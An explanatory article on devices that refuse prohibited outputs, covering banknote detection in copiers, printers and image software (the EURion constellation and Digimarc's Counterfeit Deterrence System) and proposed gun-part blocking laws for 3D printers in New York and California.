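# Devices that refuse prohibited outputs: banknote detection in printers and gun-part blocking in 3D printers

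## What does it mean for a device to refuse a prohibited output?

Some machines inspect a user's job and stop if the result would be prohibited, such as a banknote or a gun part. Banknotes are the established case. According to Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS*, Photoshop contains a counterfeit deterrence system (CDS) that prevents customers from opening detailed images of banknotes. Adobe added it at the request of the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which by its own count has 36 central banks and note-printing authorities as members. According to Mitchell's *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*, when a user tries to process a banknote image in a program with the system, the process stops and the user sees a link to the central banks' website and a dialog box with a message that the application does not support unauthorised processing of the banknote design.

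3D printers, which build objects from thin layers of plastic or another material, may also come to refuse to print gun parts. The statute in New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) describes a printer that holds every job until a detection program has cleared the file. Such a printer would refuse the design for a pistol frame, but so far it exists only as a description in law. New York will not write rules while a working group finds the technology infeasible. California's law, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), has no effect on sales unless the standards body ASTM International publishes a standard showing that the technology can work.

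Banknote detection in printers and gun-part blocking in 3D printers are both content-level refusal, meaning the device declines a job because of what the output would be, regardless of who is asking. Refusal takes two operations: a detector, which is a program or a circuit, classifies the job as prohibited or not, and a separate control stops the machine if the job is prohibited. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026) analyses a June 2026 draft of the bill, which gave the two parts separate names and performance requirements. The distinction matters because even an excellent detector cannot stop jobs that reach the printer without passing through it.

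The classification does not depend on the purpose of the job. In January 2004 an Adobe manager, Kevin Connor, drafted a reply to customers who had just discovered the CDS in their software. Foster (2004), in *Cat's out of the bag*, circulated the draft to officials at the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the Secret Service. Connor conceded that the system would stop people from scanning their own banknotes even for legal uses. He suggested that anyone with a lawful use ask the central bank for an image that Photoshop would open.

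### Refusing, vetting, tracing and punishing

Governments have other ways to keep people from making forbidden things, and arguments about refusing machines often run them together.

Content-level refusal checks what a device is asked to produce, and the detector has no information about the user. An art director and a counterfeiter who open the same banknote scan therefore get the same dialog box. A background check instead examines the buyer. Popular Science's *New York considers background check for 3D printers* reports on a bill, A2228, that would require fingerprints and a criminal-record check from anyone buying a 3D printer able to make a firearm or any component of one. The state would have up to 15 days to review each buyer. A person with a felony conviction would be denied a printer, but a person with a clean record would get one that makes whatever its owner sends it, including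 gun parts.

Laws can still take the customer into account when they determine which printers need a detector. California's final text exempts printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry, and the June draft would also have exempted printers built for and sold exclusively to aerospace, automotive and biomedical companies, among others. A printer that has a detector accepts or refuses a job based on the file alone.

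Tracing starts once the output exists. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that federal law requires US manufacturers and importers to put serial numbers on guns so that police can trace a recovered weapon back towards its buyer. The number does not prevent anyone from making a gun, and police find ghost guns hard to trace because these privately made firearms lack one. A device that refuses to produce the output leaves no object to trace and need not record the attempt. CBCDG's *CDS* states that the banknote system does not track the use of computers or imaging tools and that independent testing confirmed this, though it does not name the testers. A refusing device could also be designed to report its user. Smith (2004), in *HP printers and currency anti-copying measures*, reported finding banknote-blocking code in printer software and asked whether later versions would "phone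 home" with the name of the file and the user's email address.

The New York package that contains the printer rule also relies on the threat of punishment. It makes it a crime to manufacture certain 3D-printed firearms and to unlawfully possess, sell or distribute the blueprints, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. The printer rule instead regulates sellers. Under the section in New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), nobody may sell or deliver a 3D printer in the state unless it has "blocking technology", the statutory name for the hold-and-check arrangement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026), this is what is new in the two states' approach, since earlier laws targeted the people making the guns.

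Critics doubt that a check in the printer adds anything to existing law. David Tobin, who runs a community manufacturing organisation, told the trade site 3DPrint.com that the conduct is already illegal and that the state should enforce the laws it has. Everytown for Gun Safety, the advocacy group that sponsored the California bill, answers that existing laws prohibit and deter the conduct, while a check in the printer would prevent it. Tobin is right that the printer rule forbids no gun that was lawful before. But the threat of punishment does little to deter someone who does not expect to be caught, while a check in the printer is useless if the detector does not recognise the file or the printer has no detector. Because the two measures fail in different cases, the existence of one is a poor argument against the other.

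### From a banknote to a copy

Copying a banknote at home takes several machines and programs. A scanner measures the light that the paper reflects and sends the computer a grid of coloured dots. An image program opens the grid as a picture, which the user can crop, correct or enlarge. When the user presses "print", the printer driver, a program that the printer's maker supplies, translates the picture into commands for that model. The printer follows the commands and puts ink on paper. Someone who downloads a picture of a note doesn't need the scanner. A colour copier combines a scanner and a printer, and has its own detector, which responds to the EURion constellation, a pattern of small circles on the note.

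A check can sit at any of these points. *Software Detection of Currency* (2004), a web page of test results, reported that recent printers, scanners and image programs all identified pictures of currency and refused to process them. It tested two image programs, Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro, and both gave the same results on the same borderline pictures, which suggests that they share a detector. The evidence for a check in the driver comes from Smith, who searched his computer for the address of the central banks' website and found it in the driver of his HP photo printer. Other users had written in newsgroups that their HP printers printed about an inch of a banknote and then stopped. These reports are anecdotes, but they fit what Smith found. *CDS* (2008), a confidential draft statement for the companies involved, claimed that all the major inkjet manufacturers were phasing deterrence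 measures into their products.

How many jobs a check covers depends on where it runs. A detector in an image program covers that program's users, one in the printer driver covers every program that prints through it, and one inside the printer covers every job the printer receives.

Where the check takes place also determines how much lawful activity it interrupts. Photoshop stops users when they open the file, so it also stops someone who only wants to look at the picture or put it on a website. A check at the printer does not affect that person. The earlier check is therefore more intrusive, even though it covers fewer print jobs.

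### From a design to an object

3D printing begins in a design program, where someone draws the object. The program saves a model file, often in the STL format, which describes the object's outer surface as a mesh of small triangles. Most gun designs enter a household as downloaded model files. A program called a slicer then cuts the model into horizontal layers and writes G-code, a list of instructions for where the nozzle should move and how much material it should lay down. The printer's firmware, the software inside the machine, reads the G-code line by line and drives the motors and heaters to build the object from the bottom up.

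The June draft of the California bill described two places for the detector. It could be in the slicer, where it would examine the model file and block the writing of G-code for any file it flagged. The printer would then have to accept G-code only from that slicer, since otherwise the user could prepare the job in another. The detector could instead be in the firmware, where it would examine the G-code itself, whatever program wrote it. The draft also allowed other designs compatible with open-source software. California's legislature dropped this list from the final text, but the definitions in both California's and New York's laws are broad enough to cover either arrangement. New York's expressly lists STL files, other design files and "geometric code", meaning G-code.

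A detector in the slicer works on a complete description of the shape, which is easier to compare with a known gun part than a list of movements is, but the owner loses the freedom to choose a slicer. A detector in the firmware lets the owner use any slicer, but it has to infer the finished object's shape from those movements. A check could in principle run earlier, in the design program, like Photoshop's check for banknotes, but neither state asks for this.

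### Lists, errors and base rates

A detector sorts jobs by one of two basic kinds of rule. With a deny-list, the device refuses whatever is on the list and permits everything else. For example, New York's criminal justice division may keep a library of gun blueprints, including scans of seized weapons, for detectors to compare files with. With an allow-list, the device permits only what is listed, as when a school sets its printer to accept only files that a teacher has approved.

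A deny-list can block more than exact matches. California's June draft called for detectors that would catch modified versions of listed files as well as the originals, and for regular updates to keep up with new designs. Both provisions address the weakness of deny-lists, which let anything new through until someone adds it. An allow-list has the opposite problem, since harmless new objects have to wait for approval.

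The statutes' rule is a deny-list, although their wording can suggest an allow-list because the printer must hold each job until a detector clears it. The detector clears any file that does not look like a gun or a gun part.

Any such rule makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a lawful job that the device refuses, such as a bracket that the detector mistakes for part of a pistol. A false negative is a prohibited job that it lets through, such as a counterfeiter's scan that opens normally. Tightening the rule usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives. A detector that rejects anything faintly like a gun part will miss few gun parts but stop many brackets. The June draft in California would have required limits on both error rates but barred regulators from demanding a false-negative rate of zero. For banknotes, *Software Detection of Currency* concludes that the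 detector tends to err by letting notes through, and its tests never produced a false positive.

That last result needs careful reading because a device can refuse lawful jobs for two different reasons. The detector may misidentify the object, as with the bracket, or the device may refuse a lawful use of an object it identified correctly. The 2004 tests looked only for misidentification. Ripps (2025), in *Photoshop refuses to open an image that shows money in it*, raised the second problem on Adobe's user forum, asking how merely trying to open a picture that includes money could be illegal. Photoshop had apparently recognised the money correctly. An employee replied by explaining the CDS and linking to the support page, which acknowledges that some countries permit reproduction for specific purposes. More accurate recognition can't prevent this kind of false positive in a device that judges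 content alone.

The base rate is the share of all jobs that are in fact prohibited: if one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, the base rate is 0.01%. It has a large effect on what a refusal means. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of prohibited jobs that the detector catches and *f* for the share of lawful jobs that it wrongly refuses. The share of refusals that are correct is then

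*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 99% of gun parts and wrongly refuses 1% of all other jobs. In a million jobs that include 100 gun parts, it would stop 99 of the gun parts and 9,999 lawful jobs, so about 99 of every 100 refusals would be wrong. If it wrongly refused only one lawful job in 100,000, about 91% of its refusals would be correct. When prohibited jobs are rare, the share of gun parts a detector catches is therefore of very little use for judging it without the false-positive rate.

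The share of 3D print jobs that are gun parts is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times cites an industry estimate of more than 3 million printers worldwide, and a US Department of Justice count of nearly 27,500 privately made guns that police recovered in crimes and submitted to federal authorities in 2023. The first figure counts machines, not jobs. The second covers one country, leaves out guns that police never found, and does not separate printed guns from those made in other ways. Together the figures suggest that gun parts are a small fraction of what printers make, but they are not enough to calculate that fraction.

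A proof-gated device would instead act only on a job that came with a machine-checkable proof that the job met a stated condition, called the specification. It would refuse all other jobs, including harmless ones. The banknote and gun-part cases are relevant because they, too, require someone to write down exactly what a machine owned by other people may do, and require the owners to put up with the lawful jobs it blocks.

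## How do copiers, printers and image programs recognise a banknote?

Banknote designers first relied on the limits of copying machines. Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at Cambridge, describes the sequence in *Software detection of banknote images* (2006). Notes contain fine lines that produce false patterns in a low-resolution copy, but modern high-resolution equipment reproduces the lines too well for this to work. Equipment makers then added detectors. Colour copiers came first, and they respond to the EURion constellation. Image programs, scanners and home printers followed with the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS), which responds to a different feature of the note.

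### Five small circles

The EURion constellation is a group of five circles, each about a millimetre across. *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002) reports that they are usually yellow but often green or orange. Banknotes have carried them since about 1996, usually repeated many times at different angles. Designers often hide the circles in the picture. On a former £20 note they are the heads of musical notes beside the composer Edward Elgar, and on newer US notes they are the zeros in small yellow numbers scattered over the background.

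Markus Kuhn found the pattern within weeks of the first euro notes entering circulation in January 2002. According to The Kopi's *Singapore's Money Symbol* (2019), he was a doctoral student at Cambridge when he tried to copy a £20 note on a new Xerox colour copier and instead got a message in several languages saying that copying money was illegal. A €10 note had the same result. The Kopi retold the story 17 years later, but Kuhn's own slide, dated 8 February 2002, confirms that colour copiers were refusing pounds, marks and euros, and describes the five circles. He named the pattern EURion, combining EUR, the code for the euro, with Orion, the constellation that the circles resemble.

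Other tests support him. A contributor to *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers*, a 2004 thread on a cryptography mailing list, reported that five circles on an otherwise blank sheet made one copier signal that it had found currency. *Recognizing Banknote Patterns for Protecting Economic Transactions*, a 2010 study at the University of Deusto in Spain, found that a copier refused only if it detected at least one complete constellation.

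The copier therefore recognises the five circles on any paper, not only on banknotes. Issuers of other documents take advantage of this by printing the constellation on some cheques and ownership certificates. It also appeared on settlement cheques sent in December 2025 to victims of a data breach at the US health insurer Harvard Pilgrim.

### How a machine finds the circles

A colour scanner measures the red, green and blue light that each point on the page reflects. Yellow ink absorbs blue light, so pale yellow circles that the eye barely notices on white paper show up as dark discs in the blue measurement, or blue channel. According to Kuhn's slide, a matched filter then finds the circles, and a second test checks whether they form the constellation.

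A matched filter is a small template of the shape that the machine is looking for. The program slides the template over the page and at each position (*x*, *y*) calculates a score

*s*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *t*(*i*, *j*) · *b*(*x* + *i*, *y* + *j*),

where *b* is the darkness of each pixel (each dot of the scan) in the blue channel and *t* is the template, with positive values inside the disc and negative values around it. The score is high only where a dark disc of the right size lies directly under the template. At 300 dots per inch a millimetre is about 12 pixels, so the template can be small and the search quick.

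The second test can use the distances between the circles, because these stay the same however the user lays the note on the glass. Two circles with centres at (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂) are

*d* = √((*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)²)

apart. Five circles have ten such distances, and together these fix the shape of the group, apart from its mirror image. A copier knows the resolution of its own scan and can compare the distances in millimetres. A program that opens a picture of unknown scale would have to compare the ratios between them.

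Kuhn's slide gives no distances, so this example uses an invented pattern of three circles whose centres are 3, 4 and 5 mm apart. Suppose the matched filter finds four circles on a page, at these positions in millimetres: P (10, 10), Q (11.8, 12.4), R (6.8, 12.4) and S (14, 10).

| Pair | Distance (mm) |
|---|---|
| P and Q | 3.0 |
| P and R | 4.0 |
| Q and R | 5.0 |
| P and S | 4.0 |
| Q and S | 3.3 |
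| R and S | 7.6 |

The distances between P, Q and R are all correct, so these three circles are the pattern, turned by about 53 degrees. S is a stray circle that happens to lie 4 mm from P, but no group of three that includes S has the right set of distances.

A pattern of three circles would still turn up by accident too often. If an A4 page has 1,000 dots of the right size and colour scattered at random, and a detector accepts an error of 0.1 mm, about 80 pairs of dots will happen to have the 4 mm spacing (counting each pair in both directions). Each matching pair fixes the position of every other circle, and the chance that a dot lies at each of those positions is about 0.0005. A three-circle pattern needs one more dot, so the expected number of accidental matches is 80 × 0.0005 = 0.04, or one page in 25. A five-circle pattern needs three more, so the expected number is 80 × 0.0005³, or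 about one page in 100 million. Real pages contain regular designs rather than random dots, so these figures are only a guide to how much rarer accidental matches become with two extra circles.

### Where the circles came from

The likely source is Omron, a Japanese electronics company. *Image processing device and method for identifying an input image* (Katoh, Ohmae et al., 1998) describes an invention that Omron first filed in Japan in January 1994. The patent begins with the shortcomings of an earlier detector, which tried to recognise a banknote from its ordinary appearance. A copier with this detector scanned the page four times. It located the note's watermark, measured the edges and angle of the paper, looked for a red seal in the expected place, and blocked the copy on the last pass. This was slow and needed a lot of memory to store the features of even a few notes. The copier also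 could not recognise notes issued after it left the factory until someone added their features.

Katoh and colleagues proposed printing the same small pattern on every document that people must not copy. The copier first searches a blurred, low-resolution version of the page for anything that resembles the pattern, then extracts each candidate and compares it closely, allowing for some printing errors. If the pattern is there, a signal stops the printing. The inventors expected very few false positives because an ordinary document would almost never contain the same coded pattern. They also wanted the mark to be hard for an uninformed person to notice, and criticised an alternative that put thick guidelines round the pattern because people would see the lines and could deface them.

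A later Omron patent comes closer to Kuhn's description. Sonoda, Akagi and colleagues (2000), in *Image processing method and device and scanner and printer equipped with same*, claim a method that detects marks of a specified shape and colour, then extracts a pattern made of several such marks.

The circles on real banknotes probably originate from these patents, though this is an inference. In 2004 the mailing-list thread still described the Omron connection as hearsay. In August 2005 the Reserve Bank of India used the term "Omron anti-photocopying feature" in a press release about a new 50-rupee note, and the bank presumably knows who supplies the feature it orders.

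### The Counterfeit Deterrence System

The copier detector did not stop people from counterfeiting with a scanner, a computer and an inkjet printer. According to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, the governors of the G10 central banks, those of the main industrial economies, authorised work in May 2000 on a system to deter counterfeiting by computer, the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS), and reviewed its progress in March 2004. The public learned of it in January 2004, when customers discovered it in Photoshop. The system was already widespread by then. A draft by the group, which its forecasts date to before the end of 2003, put the number of devices with the CDS in the millions and expected tens of millions by the end of that year.

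The central banks say little about how the detection software works. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes "anti-counterfeiting technologies" that stop computers and imaging tools from capturing or reproducing a protected banknote. Adobe's support page gives no further technical detail, and Adobe may not know much more itself. *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security* (Murdoch and Laurie, 2004) reports that the software is free, but that companies receive it as a compiled library without the source code. Photoshop can therefore use it without Adobe's programmers seeing how it reaches its answer. Besides Photoshop, the paper lists Paint Shop Pro, HP's printer drivers and Canon's scanner software among the products that contain it.

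The developer is Digimarc, a US company that specialises in digital watermarks. Murdoch suspected this because the detector's code contained "DMRC", Digimarc's stock-market symbol, but in his May 2004 slides, *Software Detection of Currency*, he wrote only that Digimarc "seems" to have produced it. Digimarc's *Counterfeit Deterrence System Development and License Agreement* with the Bank for International Settlements, the central banks' own bank in Basel, now confirms it. The agreement describes the CDS as an improvement to Digimarc's existing copyright-protection system and provides for work in 1999, before the G10 governors gave their authorisation. Digimarc (2022) announced an extension of the relationship to the end of 2029, and in August 2026 the company's chief executive said that the central banks' group had trusted its technology for over 25 years (Digimarc, 2026).

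The trade journal Currency News states that Digimarc's watermark is "at the heart" of the system and that the note's artwork contains it.

### How a digital watermark is detected

A traditional watermark is a design in the paper that people can see by holding it up to the light. A digital watermark is a set of changes too slight for people to notice but regular enough for a computer to find. The contract gives examples, with many words blacked out: generally imperceptible changes to some feature, slight local changes to a printed document, and an alteration of the paper or other base material that still feels uniform to the touch.

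The CDS's own method is secret, but a textbook scheme shows the principle. The designer chooses a secret pattern *w* that assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel, with equal numbers of each. Wherever the pattern has +1 the designer makes the picture lighter by a small amount *a*, and wherever it has −1 darker by the same amount. To look for the mark, the detector multiplies each pixel's brightness *x* by the pattern's value at that point and takes the average over all *N* pixels:

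*c* = (1/*N*) Σ *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢ.

In an unmarked picture the pluses and minuses nearly cancel, so *c* is close to zero. In a marked picture every pixel also adds the same small amount, so *c* is close to *a*.

Averaging makes an invisible mark detectable. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255 and typically varies by 50 from pixel to pixel, and the designer changes each pixel by only 2. The change can't be detected from any single pixel, but over 100,000 pixels the random error in *c* shrinks to 50/√100,000, or about 0.16. A detector that refuses every picture with *c* above 1 then has a margin of about six times the random error on each side. If the pixels varied independently, it would make a mistake less than once in a billion pictures. Neighbouring pixels in real pictures resemble one another, so a detector has to correct for this, for example by sharpening the picture first.

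The calculation works only if the detector's pattern lines up with the one in the picture, and users scan notes at odd angles and at various resolutions. One standard remedy is a frequency transform, which describes a picture by the strength of the repeating waves that make it up. Moving the picture sideways leaves these strengths unchanged. Turning or resizing it still moves them about, so the detector records each one by its angle *θ* and the logarithm of its distance *r* from the centre, known as log-polar coordinates. If the distances change by a factor *s* and the picture turns by an angle *φ*, then

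(log *r*, *θ*) becomes (log *r* + log *s*, *θ* + *φ*).

Every point has moved by the same amount in the same direction, and a computer can search for a single shift easily.

Murdoch and Laurie found steps of this kind in the CDS by running the detector on different images and comparing which instructions the computer carried out. The program splits the image into segments, sharpens them and applies a frequency transform. It then compares each value with the average of its neighbours, converts between log-polar and ordinary coordinates, and checks the resulting numbers against two thresholds. A watermark detector that has to cope with rotation and resizing would be expected to work this way. Their findings independently support the claim in Currency News, because they worked from the program and not from anything Digimarc or the central banks had published.

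### What the tests of 2004 established

When image programs began detecting banknotes, people at first assumed that the programs used the EURion constellation. Murdoch tested this for *Software Detection of Currency* by automatically generating variations on banknote images and recording which ones Photoshop CS and Paint Shop Pro refused.

Murdoch tested a piece of a £10 note that contained every constellation he knew of on the note, but the programs did not identify it as currency. When he widened the piece by a single column of pixels, they did, and they still did after he blanked out the constellations. They also refused a picture of part of a US $20 note that had no constellation. The constellation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the CDS to detect a note, and Murdoch concluded that it probably plays no part in the system.

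His tests also ruled out the belief that printers recognised currency from its overall mix of colours. A picture with exactly the same mix as a refused one, in a different arrangement, opened normally. The three smallest pieces of a £20 note that the CDS recognised were squares of about 320 to 360 pixels a side, each 1.5% to 2% of the area of the scan. Some areas triggered it more strongly than others, particularly those with fine lines whose angle changes too subtly for the eye to see. A watermark spread through the line work would produce these results, though they do not show exactly which lines carry it.

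Murdoch also considered how long the programs took. Unaltered banknotes produced the error message quickly, and ordinary pictures opened quickly, but borderline pictures took a few extra seconds. He suggested that the detector runs a series of tests and adds up a score, stopping as soon as the score is clearly high or clearly low. It would run slower and presumably more accurate tests only when the score is still unclear. This is an inference from timing, but such a design would be sensible, since almost every picture people open is nothing like a banknote.

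The direct tests in 2004 covered two programs and a handful of notes. Murdoch and Laurie list HP's drivers and Canon's scanner software as containing the same system, but that claim does not rest on a comparison of borderline images like the one for Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro. The detector may also have changed since then, because the contract requires Digimarc to report regularly on improvements.

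| | EURion constellation in copiers | CDS in programs, drivers and scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | The circles on the notes; tests in which they alone made a copier refuse | Digimarc's contract; the central banks' and Adobe's statements that the system blocks notes; tests showing that it does not depend on the circles |
| Inferred | That Omron designed the pattern and its detector | That the detector adds up a score in stages; that fine line work carries the watermark |
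| Secret | The official specification and the tolerances | The watermark itself, the source code and the reasons for the thresholds |

Digimarc and the central banks have worked to keep the last row secret. The copy of the contract that Digimarc filed with the US securities regulator in 1999 omits the other party's name. A later copy names the Bank for International Settlements but blacks out most of the definition of the CDS, and an agreement that Digimarc filed in 2025 also has gaps. Murdoch and Laurie note that computer security experts generally distrust systems that depend on secrecy, while experts on printed documents are divided. Secrecy makes a detector harder to defeat, but it also prevents outsiders from checking its error rates. Public knowledge of those rates comes largely from Murdoch's work.

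### What the user meets

Devices respond to banknotes in different ways. A copier may print a warning, as Kuhn's did. Image programs show their dialog box, and some HP printers stopped partway through a note. Engadget's *Fun with Photoshop* reports from a talk by Murdoch that some printers instead shift colours found in banknotes, so that orange comes out brown. These printers finish the job without explanation, so an innocent user would probably blame the ink.

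The central banks' group promises that consumers will notice no difference in the performance of their equipment. This is probably true for nearly everyone, given how quickly Murdoch's ordinary pictures opened. The exceptions are people with a lawful reason to reproduce a note, such as designers. Murdoch and Laurie asked in 2004 how the system would handle them. So far, the central banks have handled them outside the software, through a website that explains each country's rules.

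Many notes are not covered. The statements about the CDS refer only to "protected" banknotes, and the group's list of questions and answers does not identify them. That page lists 35 member central banks, including the European Central Bank, while another of the group's pages gives 36. China and India are not among the 35, although both print a five-circle pattern on their notes. Their circles form a pentagon, whereas Kuhn's pattern has one circle in the middle. The US $1 and $2 notes have no constellation, and neither do older versions of the higher denominations, which are still legal tender. Whether a machine refuses a note can therefore depend on the note's country, denomination and design year, as well as the machine's detector.

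### A mark made to be found

Both detectors work because a central bank controls the design of its notes and wants machines to recognise them. It can therefore print a mark on every genuine note solely for detection. The detector only needs to find that mark, which is much easier than the problem Omron's engineers had faced with watermarks, edges and red seals.

Copiers already in offices will also refuse a newly issued note without any update, as long as it carries the same circles. One pattern can serve for many currencies, so the detector's memory does not have to grow with the number of notes. The designer can also limit false positives by choosing a mark that almost never occurs by accident, as the arithmetic for five circles shows. Even so, Adobe said that it had rejected earlier versions of the CDS because they refused too many legitimate images.

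For the central bank, the most useful property of these marks is that a counterfeiter copies them along with the note. The counterfeiter wants the scan to be as faithful as possible, and a faithful scan includes the circles and the watermark. A device can therefore recognise the note without the user's cooperation, even if the user does not know the marks exist.

The method cannot protect notes printed before the issuer adopted the mark, and it works only in machines whose makers have agreed to include a detector. Above all, it needs an issuer who controls the design, as a central bank does with its banknotes. Nobody controls the design of every gun part, and a person who draws one has no reason to add a mark that would make a printer refuse it.

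## Why did manufacturers adopt banknote detection without a law?

Central banks asked the makers of copiers, printers and image programs to install banknote detectors, and many agreed although no law required it. The request was easy to grant because the central banks paid for the software and few customers had any reason to copy a banknote. The central banks could also approach the leading companies directly, and companies that refused risked regulation. The European Central Bank (ECB) asked for a compulsory rule in 2004, but no such rule seems to have followed.

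### How the central banks organised

The cooperation began with colour copiers. In the early 1990s, European central banks feared that cheap colour printing would let ordinary people forge money, according to *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based almost entirely on government documents. They formed a study group, soon expanded it to include Japan and North America, and called it SSG-2. It later became the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG). Nearly all the manufacturers were then Japanese, and they negotiated with the central banks through a single trade association, the Japan Business Machine Makers Association (JBMA).

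Much of this history is public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights organisation, asked ten federal agencies for records about codes that printers add to their pages. In December 2008 the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints US banknotes, released some records. The index, *List of documents produced to EFF FOIA request*, has 25 entries, including minutes, emails and press statements. The documents all come from one agency's files, so they show more about the central banks' planning than about the manufacturers' reasons for agreeing.

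By June 1998 the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group was planning a detector for home computers. According to the group's minutes of a meeting in Stockholm, Digimarc told delegates from 21 countries that the detector could act against copying when someone scanned a banknote, opened the file or printed it. The group had already paid for a first phase of the work, which was due to finish that November. Digimarc also said that the effect on speed should be negligible and that false positives were very unlikely. False positives were more likely than that in the early versions, which Adobe rejected.

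The delegates welcomed the technique but were unsure whether the software would withstand hackers and how quickly it would spread. They also wanted to know the size of the market before committing to royalties, which implies that the central banks, not the manufacturers, expected to pay for the copies of the software in use. They budgeted £350,000 up to mid-2000 and provisionally set aside another $1.5 million for Digimarc's later work. Members agreed to base their contributions on GDP and to pay towards every project, even one that brought them no direct benefit.

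The governors of the G10 central banks gave their public authorisation almost two years later, in May 2000. In the Bank for International Settlements' *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors* (2000), they announced that the group had begun asking manufacturers and software developers to adopt the system, and called on the industry to support it. They did not threaten legislation. Smith found that HP was shipping the detector in its printer drivers by the summer of 2002.

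According to the Federal Reserve in Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters*, the group supplied the code free of charge, and confidentiality agreements prevented the Federal Reserve from revealing how many companies used it. The papers the EFF obtained include the confidential draft statement about the major inkjet manufacturers. The companies had agreed to its wording, and it included an instruction for officials to make no other comment about any company.

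The index dates the draft to 3 November 2008, but the draft contains forecasts for 2003, so part of it is about five years older. Its claim that all these manufacturers were taking part could therefore describe the situation at either date. Outsiders had confirmed much less. In 2004, Smith and Murdoch named only one printer maker, HP.

### The Photoshop protest

Adobe released Photoshop CS, the first version with the CDS, in October 2003. According to Route Fifty, the central banks had asked the company not to publicise it, and it stayed secret for about three months. CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*, an Associated Press report from January 2004, says a customer complained on Adobe's support forum that the program behaved strangely when opening an image of a $20 note. Adobe then admitted adding the detection. Ulead, a Taiwanese competitor,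 was also blocking currency images in its graphics software.

The central banks had expected the outcry. On 7 January Adobe's Kevin Connor wrote to Richard Wall of the Bank of Canada that it had taken a little longer than he expected. Wall had already given him a communication kit for press inquiries and telephone calls, but it had nothing suitable for an online forum, so Connor drafted his own reply to customers and asked Wall to approve it. Foster, at the Federal Reserve, told colleagues that the draft needed only a few minor edits and fitted the group's communications policy.

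Many customers complained of censorship, and some feared that Adobe, having blocked banknotes, would go on to block copyrighted or adult images. Stephen Burns, who led a Photoshop users' group in San Diego, said that governments should deal with counterfeiting themselves and keep their powers out of commercial software. Jason Sheldon, a graphic designer, told The Register that the Bank of England had authorised him in writing to reproduce images of its notes, but that Photoshop still stopped him (*Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users*, 2004).

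Connor gave customers a reason to want the detector. In his draft reply, he compared a counterfeit note to a hot potato, because whoever is holding it when it is recognised as false bears the loss, and no government reimburses them. That explains why the public benefits from less counterfeiting, but not why Adobe hid the detector. Connor told the Associated Press that the company had not thought it worth mentioning because the average consumer would never encounter it. Sheldon, who was not an average consumer, found out only when his work stopped.

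The central banks' group, which by then had 27 members, announced the system on 9 March 2004, two months after the customers' discovery. According to BIS's *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004), several leading hardware and software companies had adopted it voluntarily because they recognized the harm that counterfeits can do to their customers and the public.

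### Europe considers a law

Some officials wanted a law instead of voluntary adoption. In January 2004 the Associated Press reported that the European Union already had a formal proposal to require detection technology from all software companies. In June the *Observer*, a British newspaper, reported that legislation would be drafted by the end of the year. The ECB confirmed in *Euro banknotes* (2004), an article in its August bulletin, that it wanted an EU-wide law requiring manufacturers and importers of computer hardware and software to include the group's detection modules in their products. The bank had recently announced a public consultation on the idea.

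In *Eurocrats order software to include do-not-copy-currency feature* (2004), the journalist Declan McCullagh criticized a European plan to require banknote detection in software. He argued that it assumed that users cannot change their own programs and that the supplier is subject to European law. Neither is usually true of open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and modify. His example was GIMP, a free image editor that he understood to be coordinated by students in Berkeley, California. A law could have bound every company selling image software in Europe without reaching GIMP's users.

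The proposal does not seem to have become law. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's website still carries the 2004 statement that companies adopted the system voluntarily. *Opinion of the European Central Bank* (2025), about a programme to protect the euro against counterfeiting, states that the group supports and uses systems of this kind, but it mentions no duty on manufacturers. This evidence is indirect, but if the ECB had obtained the compulsory rule it wanted, it would have had good reason to mention it there. No proposal from any other jurisdiction has come to light.

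### Why a request was enough

Several conditions made voluntary adoption possible, and the small number of manufacturers mattered most in the early years. For copiers, the central banks could negotiate with one Japanese trade association. The inkjet market was also concentrated enough for the group to refer to "all major" manufacturers. In a market with hundreds of small makers, it would not have been clear which companies to approach. A company that agreed could also expect its main competitors to receive the same request, so it had less reason to fear losing customers to a printer without a detector.

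Few customers would have switched products over banknote detection anyway. Many countries restrict the copying of banknotes, and people with a lawful reason to do it, such as Sheldon, are a small part of the market. Refusing banknotes therefore lost a manufacturer almost no sales, as long as the detector did not interfere with other work. That condition mattered to Adobe, which was willing to block banknotes but rejected early versions of the detector because they produced too many false positives. Participation was optional, so the company could wait until the detector improved.

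The direct cost was also low. Manufacturers did not have to develop or pay for a detector, and because the CDS is software, they did not have to redesign their machines. By contrast, in the 1990s the central banks favoured putting two detection systems in every colour copier, and acknowledged that this would raise the machines' cost and affect competitiveness. Two European companies, Bekaert and Arjo Wiggins, were developing the second system, which had first used steel fibres and then radio waves. In June 1998 they still had to convince the JBMA that it was viable.

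Having a single supplier made adoption simpler. Each company received the same compiled detector and did not need a different system for every currency. According to the draft statement, the experts chose the CDS partly because it could work across the banknotes of many countries and had the potential for wide use in the computer industry. The central banks had misgivings. Delegates at the Stockholm meeting noted that no feature of the euro note was supposed to depend on a single supplier. The marks for copiers belonged to the group itself, so any company could develop a detector for them, but Digimarc had built the new system partly from its own intellectual property. The delegates decided to raise the question of ownership with Digimarc. Nearly three decades later, the central banks still depend on the company.

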